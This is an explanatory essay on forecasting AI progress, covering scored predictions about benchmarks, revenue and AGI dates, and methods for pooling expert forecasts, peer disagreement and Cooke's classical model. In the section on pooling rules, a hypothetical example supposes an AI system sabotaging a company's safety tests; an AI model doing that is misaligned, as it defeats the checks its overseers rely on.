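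Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the organisers' lists joined, so those who did may be unusual. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people on the original lists, and their main conclusions didn't change. They also found that 49% of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts, so knowing exactly which expert to trust would still leave about half of the uncertainty.

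One early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. He was more bullish than most, but his own forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still too low.

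The comparison is inexact because the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a correction in June 2026 to errors in 42% of the problems, and later scores might have been lower without it. But at the end of 2025, before the correction, the score was already higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR, which tracks this measure, defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

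Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.

By 2026, however, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on every question. They thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. The institute had also asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. Correcting superforecasters' forecasts for their past pessimism about AI progress could now make those forecasts less accurate.

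### A famous problem solved decades early

Two surveys of AI researchers asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a mathematics institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the answer from the 2023 survey as 27 years, or about 2050. More than 1,000 researchers answered a later survey in the series in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

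A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so one early success does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. That depends on how much probability the researchers gave to the next two years. If they had spread their 50% evenly over 30 years, they would have given about 3% to the first two. The median had also moved four years later between the surveys, although the event was less than two years away.

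The expert panel came closer on a similar question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. This was an easier target, because substantial help would have counted, and the panel had several more months of evidence.

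Todd gave AI only a 7% chance by December 2027. He expected a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the success in mathematics. But a single correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, because so many people make public predictions about AI that somebody is likely to be right.

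### Did the most bullish forecasters do best?

If bullish forecasters understood AI better than everyone else, their forecasts for 2025 should have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Cotra came third in the survey, and Larsen had recognised AI risk specialists among the leaders.

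| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
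| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They did well on benchmarks, with errors in both directions. They did much worse on revenue, apparently because many assumed it would double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. They may not have been more skilled than the tournament's participants, since they forecast only one year ahead and already knew how fast the latest models were improving.

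Within this group, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were only slightly less accurate than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores imply for real work. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI date is more likely to be right.

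*AI 2027* made a bolder set of predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by dividing the time a change was predicted to take by the time it actually took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so progress was about a third as fast as predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

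They calculated their overall grade of 65% by averaging results within categories, such as benchmarks or computing power, and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but they consider these figures less informative. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, their revised estimate for July 2026, the same events would take 44 months, until December 2028. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts because most others underestimated the pace by more.

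AI company leaders are harder to score because they seldom give probabilities or define their terms. Todd judges them only slightly too optimistic, but by a generous standard under which a six-month prediction is a near miss if it comes true within 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies stricter rules to prominent public predictions and finds that only one of five settled predictions came true.

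The misses include the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the share passed 80% by May 2026, so the prediction looks nearly right for that company by Todd's looser standard, though not for the whole industry. The site also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which probably makes forecasters look worse than a random sample would. Neither verdict covers the leaders' most important prediction, which according to Murphy and colleagues is that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029.

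The average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to those claims. That number is easy to misread because the question asked which scenario panellists would choose in 2030 as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed the answers in its report and corrected it after a reader noticed, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

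### Where caution did better

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. The bullish forecasters in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about technology. Some had thought job losses would make AI a leading political issue in 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's results show a similar divide, though they cover only five predictions. The one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Both required AI to do well outside a test and employers to reorganise work around it. One possible reason for the divide is that a computer scientist who understands models may have no special knowledge of how hospitals hire.

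AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, so not all of AI's effects on society have been slow compared with its progress on benchmarks. AI also assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. Both facts are consistent with small effects on GDP, because $100 billion of annual revenue is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. A forecaster can therefore be right about AI companies' revenue and still be wrong about when the wider economy will change.

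### One fast period

Nearly all these results come from 2022 to 2026, when AI improved unusually quickly. Forecasters who always expect fast progress do well in such a period, whether or not they can tell a fast year from a slow one. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance every year that progress will beat the trend, and another always gives 50%, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.25 in a fast year, and 0.64 and 0.25 in a slow year. The first forecaster looks much better after one fast year but does worse over one of each, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.25.

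An earlier period gives some reason for caution. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Todd's mistake in early 2025 is also more defensible than it looks from his scores. He could not tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

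Even forecasters who follow AI closely have repeatedly underestimated its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed too conservative. By August, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year also seemed too conservative, although the author found that case more ambiguous on review.

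Groups have also revised their dates for more distant events. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Neither date can be scored yet, because the event has not happened. Sentinel now considers its earlier date too late, but the new one could be too early.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are more informative. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today, so a good forecaster's changes to the probability that an event happens by a fixed date should average about zero. The dates forecast for advanced AI by Metaculus, the researcher surveys and Sentinel have all moved sharply earlier, which suggests that the forecasters reacted too slowly to the evidence. But they were all reacting to the same few years of progress, so their revisions are no more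 independent than the three benchmark results were.

The scores should affect trust in long-range dates only to the extent that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting those dates. Nobody knows whether it does, and it is discouraging that the tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and risk estimates. Suppose a reader starts with equal trust in experts and superforecasters and puts the chance that the skill carries over at one in three. Odds of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor would justify 75% trust in them if it carries over, and trust would stay at 50% if it does not. The weighted average is 1/3 × 75% + 2/3 × 50%, or about 58%.

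Even giving the experts 58% of the weight instead of half has almost no effect on the panel's latest AGI forecasts. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so the average date moves by about three months. Both dates are around twenty years later than Sentinel's 2028, although Sentinel defines the event differently. The people with the earliest dates have made better forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which is some reason to move towards their view. But over the same period they also overestimated how quickly AI would change jobs and politics, and nobody has yet scored a forecast of anything close to AGI.

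## How can several sources be combined without contradiction?

A combined forecast depends on the pooling rule as well as on the weight each source gets. Two people who start from the same estimates and weight them equally can still reach very different forecasts if they use different pooling rules.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century and another gives 50%. The plain average, which statisticians call linear pooling, is 25.5%.

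The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1% means odds of 1/99 and 50% means odds of 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is √(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.10. Converting back to a probability gives 0.10/1.10, or about 9%.

For moderate probabilities, the rules give similar results. Estimates of 20% and 60% have a plain average of 40%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 38%. The results can differ much more when one estimate is very small. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the plain average is 25.5% and the geometric mean gives 9%. If the first expert said one in a million instead, the plain average would still be about 25%, but the geometric mean would give 0.1%. The choice of rule can therefore change a decision. A safeguard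 that costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. With the estimates of 1% and 50%, it is worth buying under the plain average but not under the geometric mean.

The plain average is right when one of the experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a reader who knows nothing about the subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The same reasoning applies to models with incompatible assumptions, such as one in which today's methods lead to AGI and one in which they cannot.

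The geometric mean makes more sense than the plain average when each expert has already weighed all the considerations, including the chance of being wrong. An expert who then says one in a million must have strong evidence, which the plain average barely reflects. But if that expert has made a mistake, the geometric mean can be far too low. If one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, but few people would consider the house safe enough to sleep in.

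One forecaster scored the geometric mean and the plain average of forecasts on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. The geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130 and the plain average 0.138, where lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a larger gain than switching from the plain average to the geometric mean. This is modest evidence for the geometric mean on ordinary questions, but it cannot show which method is better for catastrophes that have never happened.

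### Why no rule has every desirable property

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, survey the properties that people want from a rule for pooling forecasts and the proofs that none of the usual rules can have them all. One such property is that experts should get the same result whether they combine their forecasts before or after learning something new.

The plain average gives different results depending on whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose the experts at 1% and 50% learn that an AI system has sabotaged a company's safety tests, and both think this is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by nine, which raises their forecasts to 8.3% and 90%, with an average of 49%. Averaging first and then multiplying the odds by nine gives 75%. The geometric mean of the odds gives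 47% in either order.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this failure is serious, because the experts' weights should change too. Suppose that the sabotage had a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The more worried expert would then have given the sabotage a 50% chance beforehand, and the other about 11%. If their weights shift in proportion to those chances, to 82% and 18%, the average forecast of catastrophe is 75% whether the forecasts are combined before or after the experts learn of the sabotage. Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that this adjustment works in general. Anyone who averages forecasts about AI should therefore keep moving weight towards the people who gave a higher probability to what has happened.

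The geometric mean has trouble when someone merges outcomes. In this example, two experts agree that there is a 50% chance of AGI arriving after 2040 but disagree about the years before:

| | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Second expert | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Plain average | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100% | 22% | 22% | 56% |

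The geometric mean gives 56% for a date after 2040, although both experts said 50%. It would have given 50% if the organiser had asked only about "before 2040" and "after 2040". The way a survey divides the years can therefore change the pooled forecast, even if no expert's opinion changes. The plain average gives 50% however the years are divided.

Experts may also agree that two events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, an optimist and a pessimist might agree that whether AI designs an approved drug by 2030 is independent of whether AI wins a literary prize by 2030. The optimist gives each event a 0.9 chance, so the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The pessimist gives each 0.1, so the chance of both is 0.01. Averaging their forecasts gives each event a 0.5 chance and both together (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.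 But if the events were independent in the averaged forecast, the chance of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A group that used both 0.41 and 0.25 as the probability that both events happen could lose money for certain. It would pay 41 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if both happen, and sell the same bet for 25 cents. The figure of 0.41 is reasonable if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. News of the drug would then be evidence that the optimist is right, which makes the prize more likely too, so the group would be wrong to keep treating the events as independent. The geometric mean gives 0.25 when applied to the four possible combinations of these events, but Elkin and Pettigrew explain that it fails to preserve independence in other cases.

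These conflicts are unavoidable. Mathematicians have proved that only weighted averages meet two simple requirements: if everyone gives an event the same probability, the group does too, and the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. But Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that, unless one person has all the weight, an average with fixed weights can give different answers depending on whether the group averages its probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. No rule can therefore meet both requirements and handle new evidence consistently without giving one person all the weight.

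One option is to keep the forecasts separate. Elkin and Pettigrew find that a group that does this with its members' probabilities satisfies versions of all their conditions. This works well if the same decision is best whether the probability is 1% or 50%. Otherwise, someone still has to choose a single probability or a way to decide without one.

### Treating an expert's statement as evidence

In some cases every kind of average gives the wrong answer. For example, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. The third player is therefore certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

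The Bayesian alternative to averaging is to ask how likely the experts would be to say what they said if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it were not. The decision analyst Peter Morris developed this approach in 1974. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) illustrate it in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* with the example of someone who hears a weather forecast.

They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, about +1 for 73% and −1 for 27%. In their example, the listener initially thinks rain is 50% likely. The listener also believes that the forecaster's stated log-odds average +1 before rainy days and −1 before dry ones, with a variance of 1.25 in each case. If the statements follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives

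listener's log-odds = 2 × stated log-odds / 1.25.

When the forecaster says 67%, the stated log-odds are 0.7, so the listener's are 1.12, which is a probability of 75%. The listener ends up more confident than the forecaster because this forecaster tends to be too cautious. If the statements varied more, with a variance of 4.25, the listener would reach only 58% after hearing the same 67%. A forecaster's numbers can also be informative without being calibrated. Lindley and colleagues point out that if someone always says 60% before rain and 40% before dry weather, the listener can be certain which is coming.

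With a second forecaster, the listener has to judge how far the two overlap. If both have the skill in the original example and both say 67%, the result depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between the forecasters' errors | Listener's probability of rain |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 90% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 75% |

Both averaging rules would give 67% in every row. They leave out the overlap, whereas the Bayesian approach makes the listener estimate it.

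To use this approach with ten experts, a listener needs an initial probability, an estimate of what each expert would say if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a correlation for each of the 45 pairs of experts. For weather forecasts, past records can supply most of this, but nobody has records of what experts say before AGI arrives. The listener would have to guess, and the guesses could determine the answer. Lindley and colleagues call the method more difficult than reconciling one person's inconsistent estimates, but essential for someone who consults several experts.

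They also note that it makes no formal difference whether two estimates come from two people or from one person using two methods. A forecaster who combines an extrapolation with a detailed model therefore also needs to estimate how much the two overlap.

AI systems can now apply the approach to individual pieces of evidence. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the expert panel of the same name), a language model reads each piece separately and judges how strongly it supports each possible answer. A fixed formula then combines these judgements with a starting probability. On most measures this was more accurate than asking the model to read everything and give a forecast. The program also keeps only one item from each group of evidence with a common source, so five articles about the same report count once.

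### Counting the same opinion twice

Overlap is harder to notice when one forecast feeds into another. In a hypothetical example, a survey of experts gives 2040 for some AI milestone, while new data on AI progress point to 2030. A modeller averages the two and publishes 2035. Before the next survey, the experts read about the model and move halfway towards it, to mid-2037. The original survey and the new data were ten years apart, but the next survey and the model differ by only two and a half.

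Nobody has learned anything since the model came out, so the two methods are not confirming each other, though a reader might think they are. If the modeller now adds the new survey to the model, its date moves to late 2033, and experts who again move halfway towards it will say mid-2035. Repeating this would eventually bring both dates to 2030, because each new version of the model counts the same data again.

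The modeller can prevent this by publishing a version of the model that leaves out the survey, and the survey's organisers can ask for estimates before showing respondents the model. A reader can then combine versions that do not draw on each other.

Forecasters who defer to one another create the same problem. Suppose that four people publish forecasts in turn, and each one after the first moves halfway from their own impression towards the average of the forecasts already published:

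| | Independent impression | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% |
| Chloe | 20% | 35% |
| Dev | 20% | 32.5% |
| Average | 30% | 42% |

Ana's opinion makes up 55% of the published average instead of a quarter, only because she spoke first. The forecasts also look closer together than the opinions behind them. It was reasonable for people to listen to each other, since doing so may have improved each person's own forecast, but the reader is wrong to average the results as if they were independent.

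Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland on one input to his AI forecast, so averaging their forecasts counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. Kokotajlo disclosed the deferral, so readers can allow for the overlap.

If all four people report their independent impressions separately, a reader can average those and get 30%. This removes the effect of adopting other people's numbers, but not the effect of reading the same articles or learning from the same teacher. At best, then, impressions are independent of other people's conclusions, but not of their arguments.

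### How much weight should one's own view keep?

Philosophers have studied this question mainly for "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence who are equally good at judging it. In a case by David Christensen, friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both of them should now consider the two answers equally likely.

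*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the "equal weight view" with the example of a horse race. You and a friend are equally good at judging which horse won, but you think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you could be equally confident in every later disagreement. After 100 of them, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that you were the better judge without checking a single result. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident.

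The view seems to leave people with few convictions if they apply it to everything, since well-informed people disagree about most interesting questions. Elga replies that in complicated disputes people seldom count their opponents as peers, because they disagree about many related questions as well. Larsen and the superforecasters, for example, also disagreed about reference classes and what counts as a good argument. But this reply makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees often enough. Christensen guards against this by requiring people to explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A forecaster could do that by comparing track records on questions that have resolved.

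Critics think that giving peers equal weight ignores who has judged the evidence correctly. Thomas Kelly at first argued that someone who has done so may keep their conclusion even if a peer disagrees. Kelly (2010) takes the more moderate position that the original evidence and the disagreement both count, in proportions that vary from case to case. Jennifer Lackey adds that if a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, it is sensible to conclude that something is wrong with the colleague. These objections are persuasive when the evidence is overwhelming, but they give little guidance about the date of AGI, because people who have misjudged the evidence on that question feel much the same as people who have judged it well.

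The equal weight view also has formal problems. Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) finds the most obvious ways of stating it in terms of probability untenable. Alastair Wilson's *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2010) shows that splitting the difference and then learning new evidence can give a different result from learning the evidence first, as also happens with the plain average. Brian Weatherson observes that the view is itself a philosophical position, so its supporters have to decide what to do when their peers reject it. Elga's *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010) accepts that a view which always recommends giving ground can be incoherent in this case, and proposes giving ground on other subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

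Most readers of AI forecasts know less than the experts, so they need to weight their own views and the experts' views unequally. If everyone's errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of those errors. A reader whose typical error is twice that of each of five experts should then give their own view about 5% of the weight. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another but none with the reader's, that share rises to about 15%, because the five experts together provide much less information than five independent sources would. The larger share is not justified for a reader who formed an opinion by reading those experts.

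Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that one's own conviction should count no more than that of any one peer, and far less than an expert's. Lewis imagines two peers who have discussed whether a tree is an oak and end up at 80% and 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and would on average be more accurate than someone who always favoured one of the two. Lewis concludes that the peers should also say 60%. If one of them then adjusts the 60% towards their own view, they count that view twice, because the average already includes it.

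Lewis recommends that anyone who thinks they have an argument the experts have missed should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. Lewis also asks people who point to experts' biases how they themselves are any better, since a biased expert may still know much more than they do.

Modesty is harder to apply when the experts have no track record on the question. A reader who wants to defer about AGI must first choose among AI researchers, superforecasters and staff at AI companies, and that choice can move the forecast date by decades. One critic of Lewis's position argues that people sometimes have to assess the arguments themselves to decide whom to count as a peer or a superior. This seems right for AI, although it is a better reason to examine the arguments than to be confident in one's own answer.

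The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book that appeared at about the same time. He criticised a broader view than the strong version that Lewis defended on the website LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Yudkowsky argued that experts deserve trust only where they have incentives to find and use the right answer. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had considered far too tight. The bank's officials knew more economics than he did, but they personally lost little by being wrong. Yudkowsky also argued that competent people need not doubt themselves just because cranks feel equally sure, in the same way that people who are awake can know it even though a dreamer may not realise they are dreaming.

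The point about incentives is a useful test of expert groups, including AI companies, whose forecasts affect their investment. But a few successes like the Bank of Japan case do not show how often people who overrule experts are right. Yudkowsky had also sided with some economists against others, so he was choosing between experts more than rejecting them. Like Kelly's early view, the comparison with dreaming does not help people who are unsure whether they are the competent person or the crank.

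### Arguing from one view and acting on another

A popular compromise is to argue from one's independent impression but act on a combined estimate. A researcher might say, "My impression is 60%, but after hearing from others I believe 35%", then defend the 60% in debate and use the 35% when deciding where to work. A participant in the discussion of Lewis's essay traced this distinction between "impressions" and "beliefs" to the comments on a 2008 post by Hal Finney about naming beliefs.

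This protects the group from some of modesty's side effects. A commenter on the same essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each guess mixed the person's own observation with the average so far. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If they had announced their own observations, each could still have used the average privately.

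The compromise depends on people keeping the two numbers separate. Someone who argues for 60% every day may come to believe it, and readers may mistake an impression for a considered forecast, much as readers of *AI 2027* took its scenario for the authors' median. Labelling both numbers helps readers tell them apart and lets others score each one, which would show whether deferring has made the person more accurate. But labelling does not settle how to calculate the combined estimate. A person who averages 1% and 50% would buy the $10 billion safeguard, but one who uses the geometric mean would not.

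A field may do better if some researchers act on their own impressions instead of the combined view, since a failed project does little harm and a success benefits everyone. If 100 researchers all believe that one approach to AI safety has a 60% chance of being better than another, and they all act on that belief, nobody will try the second approach.

When one person's mistake can harm everyone, each person should act on the combined estimate rather than on their own impression. Suppose ten companies each have a dangerous AI model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If every company acts on its own impression, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company whose staff are unusually confident that its model is safe should still argue its case, but should not release the model until the combined estimate supports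 doing so.

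## How can reliance on experts be checked before the outcome is known?

Any method of combining forecasts requires deciding how far to trust each source. For distant events, an analyst must decide this before the outcome is known. The analyst can test experts on questions with known answers, ask them to predict one another's answers, look for contradictions between their forecasts, and examine their reasons.

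### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of testing experts on seed questions, which he called the "classical model" because its calibration score resembles a classical statistical test. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels on subjects such as dams, volcanoes and nuclear accidents, in which 521 experts gave about 67,000 judgements.

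Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, often about ten, from their own field. For each quantity, they give the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Cooke and Goossens (1999) explain in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that a single best guess is not enough, because it does not show how uncertain the expert is and because the sizes of errors are hard to compare between quantities on different scales, such as years and dollars.

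The three numbers create four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest number, and 5% above that. Let *p* be these expected shares and *s* the shares that occurred over *N* seed questions. The analyst calculates

2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals,

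which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the chance that someone whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. The analyst finds it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation when there are few questions. A score near zero means that the expert's probabilities are probably wrong.

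The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the quantity and compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range. If the expert gives probability *p* to an interval that covers a share *w* of the range, the score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*w*) over all the intervals. The analyst then averages the scores across questions. The calculation does not use the true value, so experts can raise their information scores by giving narrower ranges.

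The analyst averages the experts' distributions, weighting each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff are left out, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

For example, suppose that Ruth and Paul each forecast AI's scores on ten benchmarks. On a typical question, both give a median of 50, but Ruth's range runs from 30 to 70 and Paul's from 45 to 55. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, Ruth's information score is

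2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.20) ≈ 0.55,

and Paul's is 1.76. The true scores then come out as follows:

| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Truth below the range | 0 | 3 |
| Between the lowest number and the median | 5 | 2 |
| Between the median and the highest number | 4 | 2 |
| Truth above the range | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 |
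| Product | 0.376 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99% | 1% |

Paul's answers were three times as informative, but his 90% ranges contained only four of the ten true scores. If they had contained six, with two misses on each side and the rest split evenly, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight 32%. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

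Ten questions are too few for fine distinctions between experts. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, gets a calibration score of 0.55. If one answer instead falls below its range and another falls above, the score rises to 0.83, so a gap of that size between two experts could easily be due to luck.

### What makes a consensus rational?

Cooke wanted a group to agree on a method before seeing its result, even if individual members kept their own opinions. He set four conditions for this "rational consensus":

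- **Scrutiny:** competent reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the result.
- **Empirical control:** the analyst tests experts' judgements against observations.
- **Neutrality:** the method encourages experts to state what they believe.
- **Fairness:** nobody prejudges the experts before the analyst has processed their answers.

Anyone who then rejects the result has to show that it violates a necessary condition, not just that they dislike it. The classical model is neutral because, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs.

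Cooke and Goossens distinguish this aim from two others. A census represents the views of a field, so on a panel of five it might give an expert whose view is rare in the field a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. A political consensus gives interested groups equal representation. The large surveys of AI researchers are close to a census, and citizens' assemblies are closer to a political consensus. Both can be useful, but neither tests whether the participants forecast well.

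Empirical control works only if someone has made relevant measurements. Cooke and Goossens think expert judgement is for questions that fall between the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the preferences of a god, on which nobody can be an expert. For such questions, related measurements exist but the quantity of interest cannot practically be measured. They advise an analyst who cannot find relevant seed questions to give up on rational consensus and choose another aim. The date when AI could replace the best researchers is a borderline case, because METR and others measure much about AI research but people disagree about what those measurements imply for full automation.

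### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 27 of the 45 panels, Cooke's weights scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. Equal weights scored best in one panel, and the best expert beat both combinations in two.

These results make the method look better than it is, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting techniques do better on the data used to set them up than on fresh data. The score also doesn't measure how far the median is from the truth. In a panel on office rents, equal weighting gave medians slightly closer to the actual rents, although its ranges were much worse calibrated.

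In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tried a stricter test. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights, and used the new weights to predict its answer. Cooke's weights then had no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in predicting its answer.

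Abigail Colson and Cooke reported a better test in 2017, using 33 newer panels. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

However, on the new questions Cooke's weights had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights. Their information score was about twice as high, so their combined score, the product of the two, was about 1.5 times that of equal weights. Cooke's weights are therefore better only if we accept that product as the measure of success. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI before 2030 may care more about a range that contains the truth than about a narrow one, and could reasonably prefer equal weights. The tests also measured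 success on seed questions, so they cannot show that the advantage carries over to the questions of interest.

### Seed questions for AI

A good seed question requires the same knowledge as the question of interest. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field. A panel on space debris went wrong because the seed questions asked for the number of tracked fragments that entered orbit in particular years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and gave answers that assumed steady growth, so their scores showed little about their expertise.

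A panel on Dutch flood defences had better seed questions. Its experts estimated how far actual water levels would differ from predicted ones. The seed questions covered levels about 2 metres above the baseline, and the questions of interest covered levels above 3.5 metres. An AI panel could likewise use less extreme versions of its questions of interest as seed questions. These might include how much AI will speed up programmers in METR's next experiment, or what share of Anthropic's research AI will complete with only high-level supervision next quarter. Forecasts of full automation already depend on both quantities.

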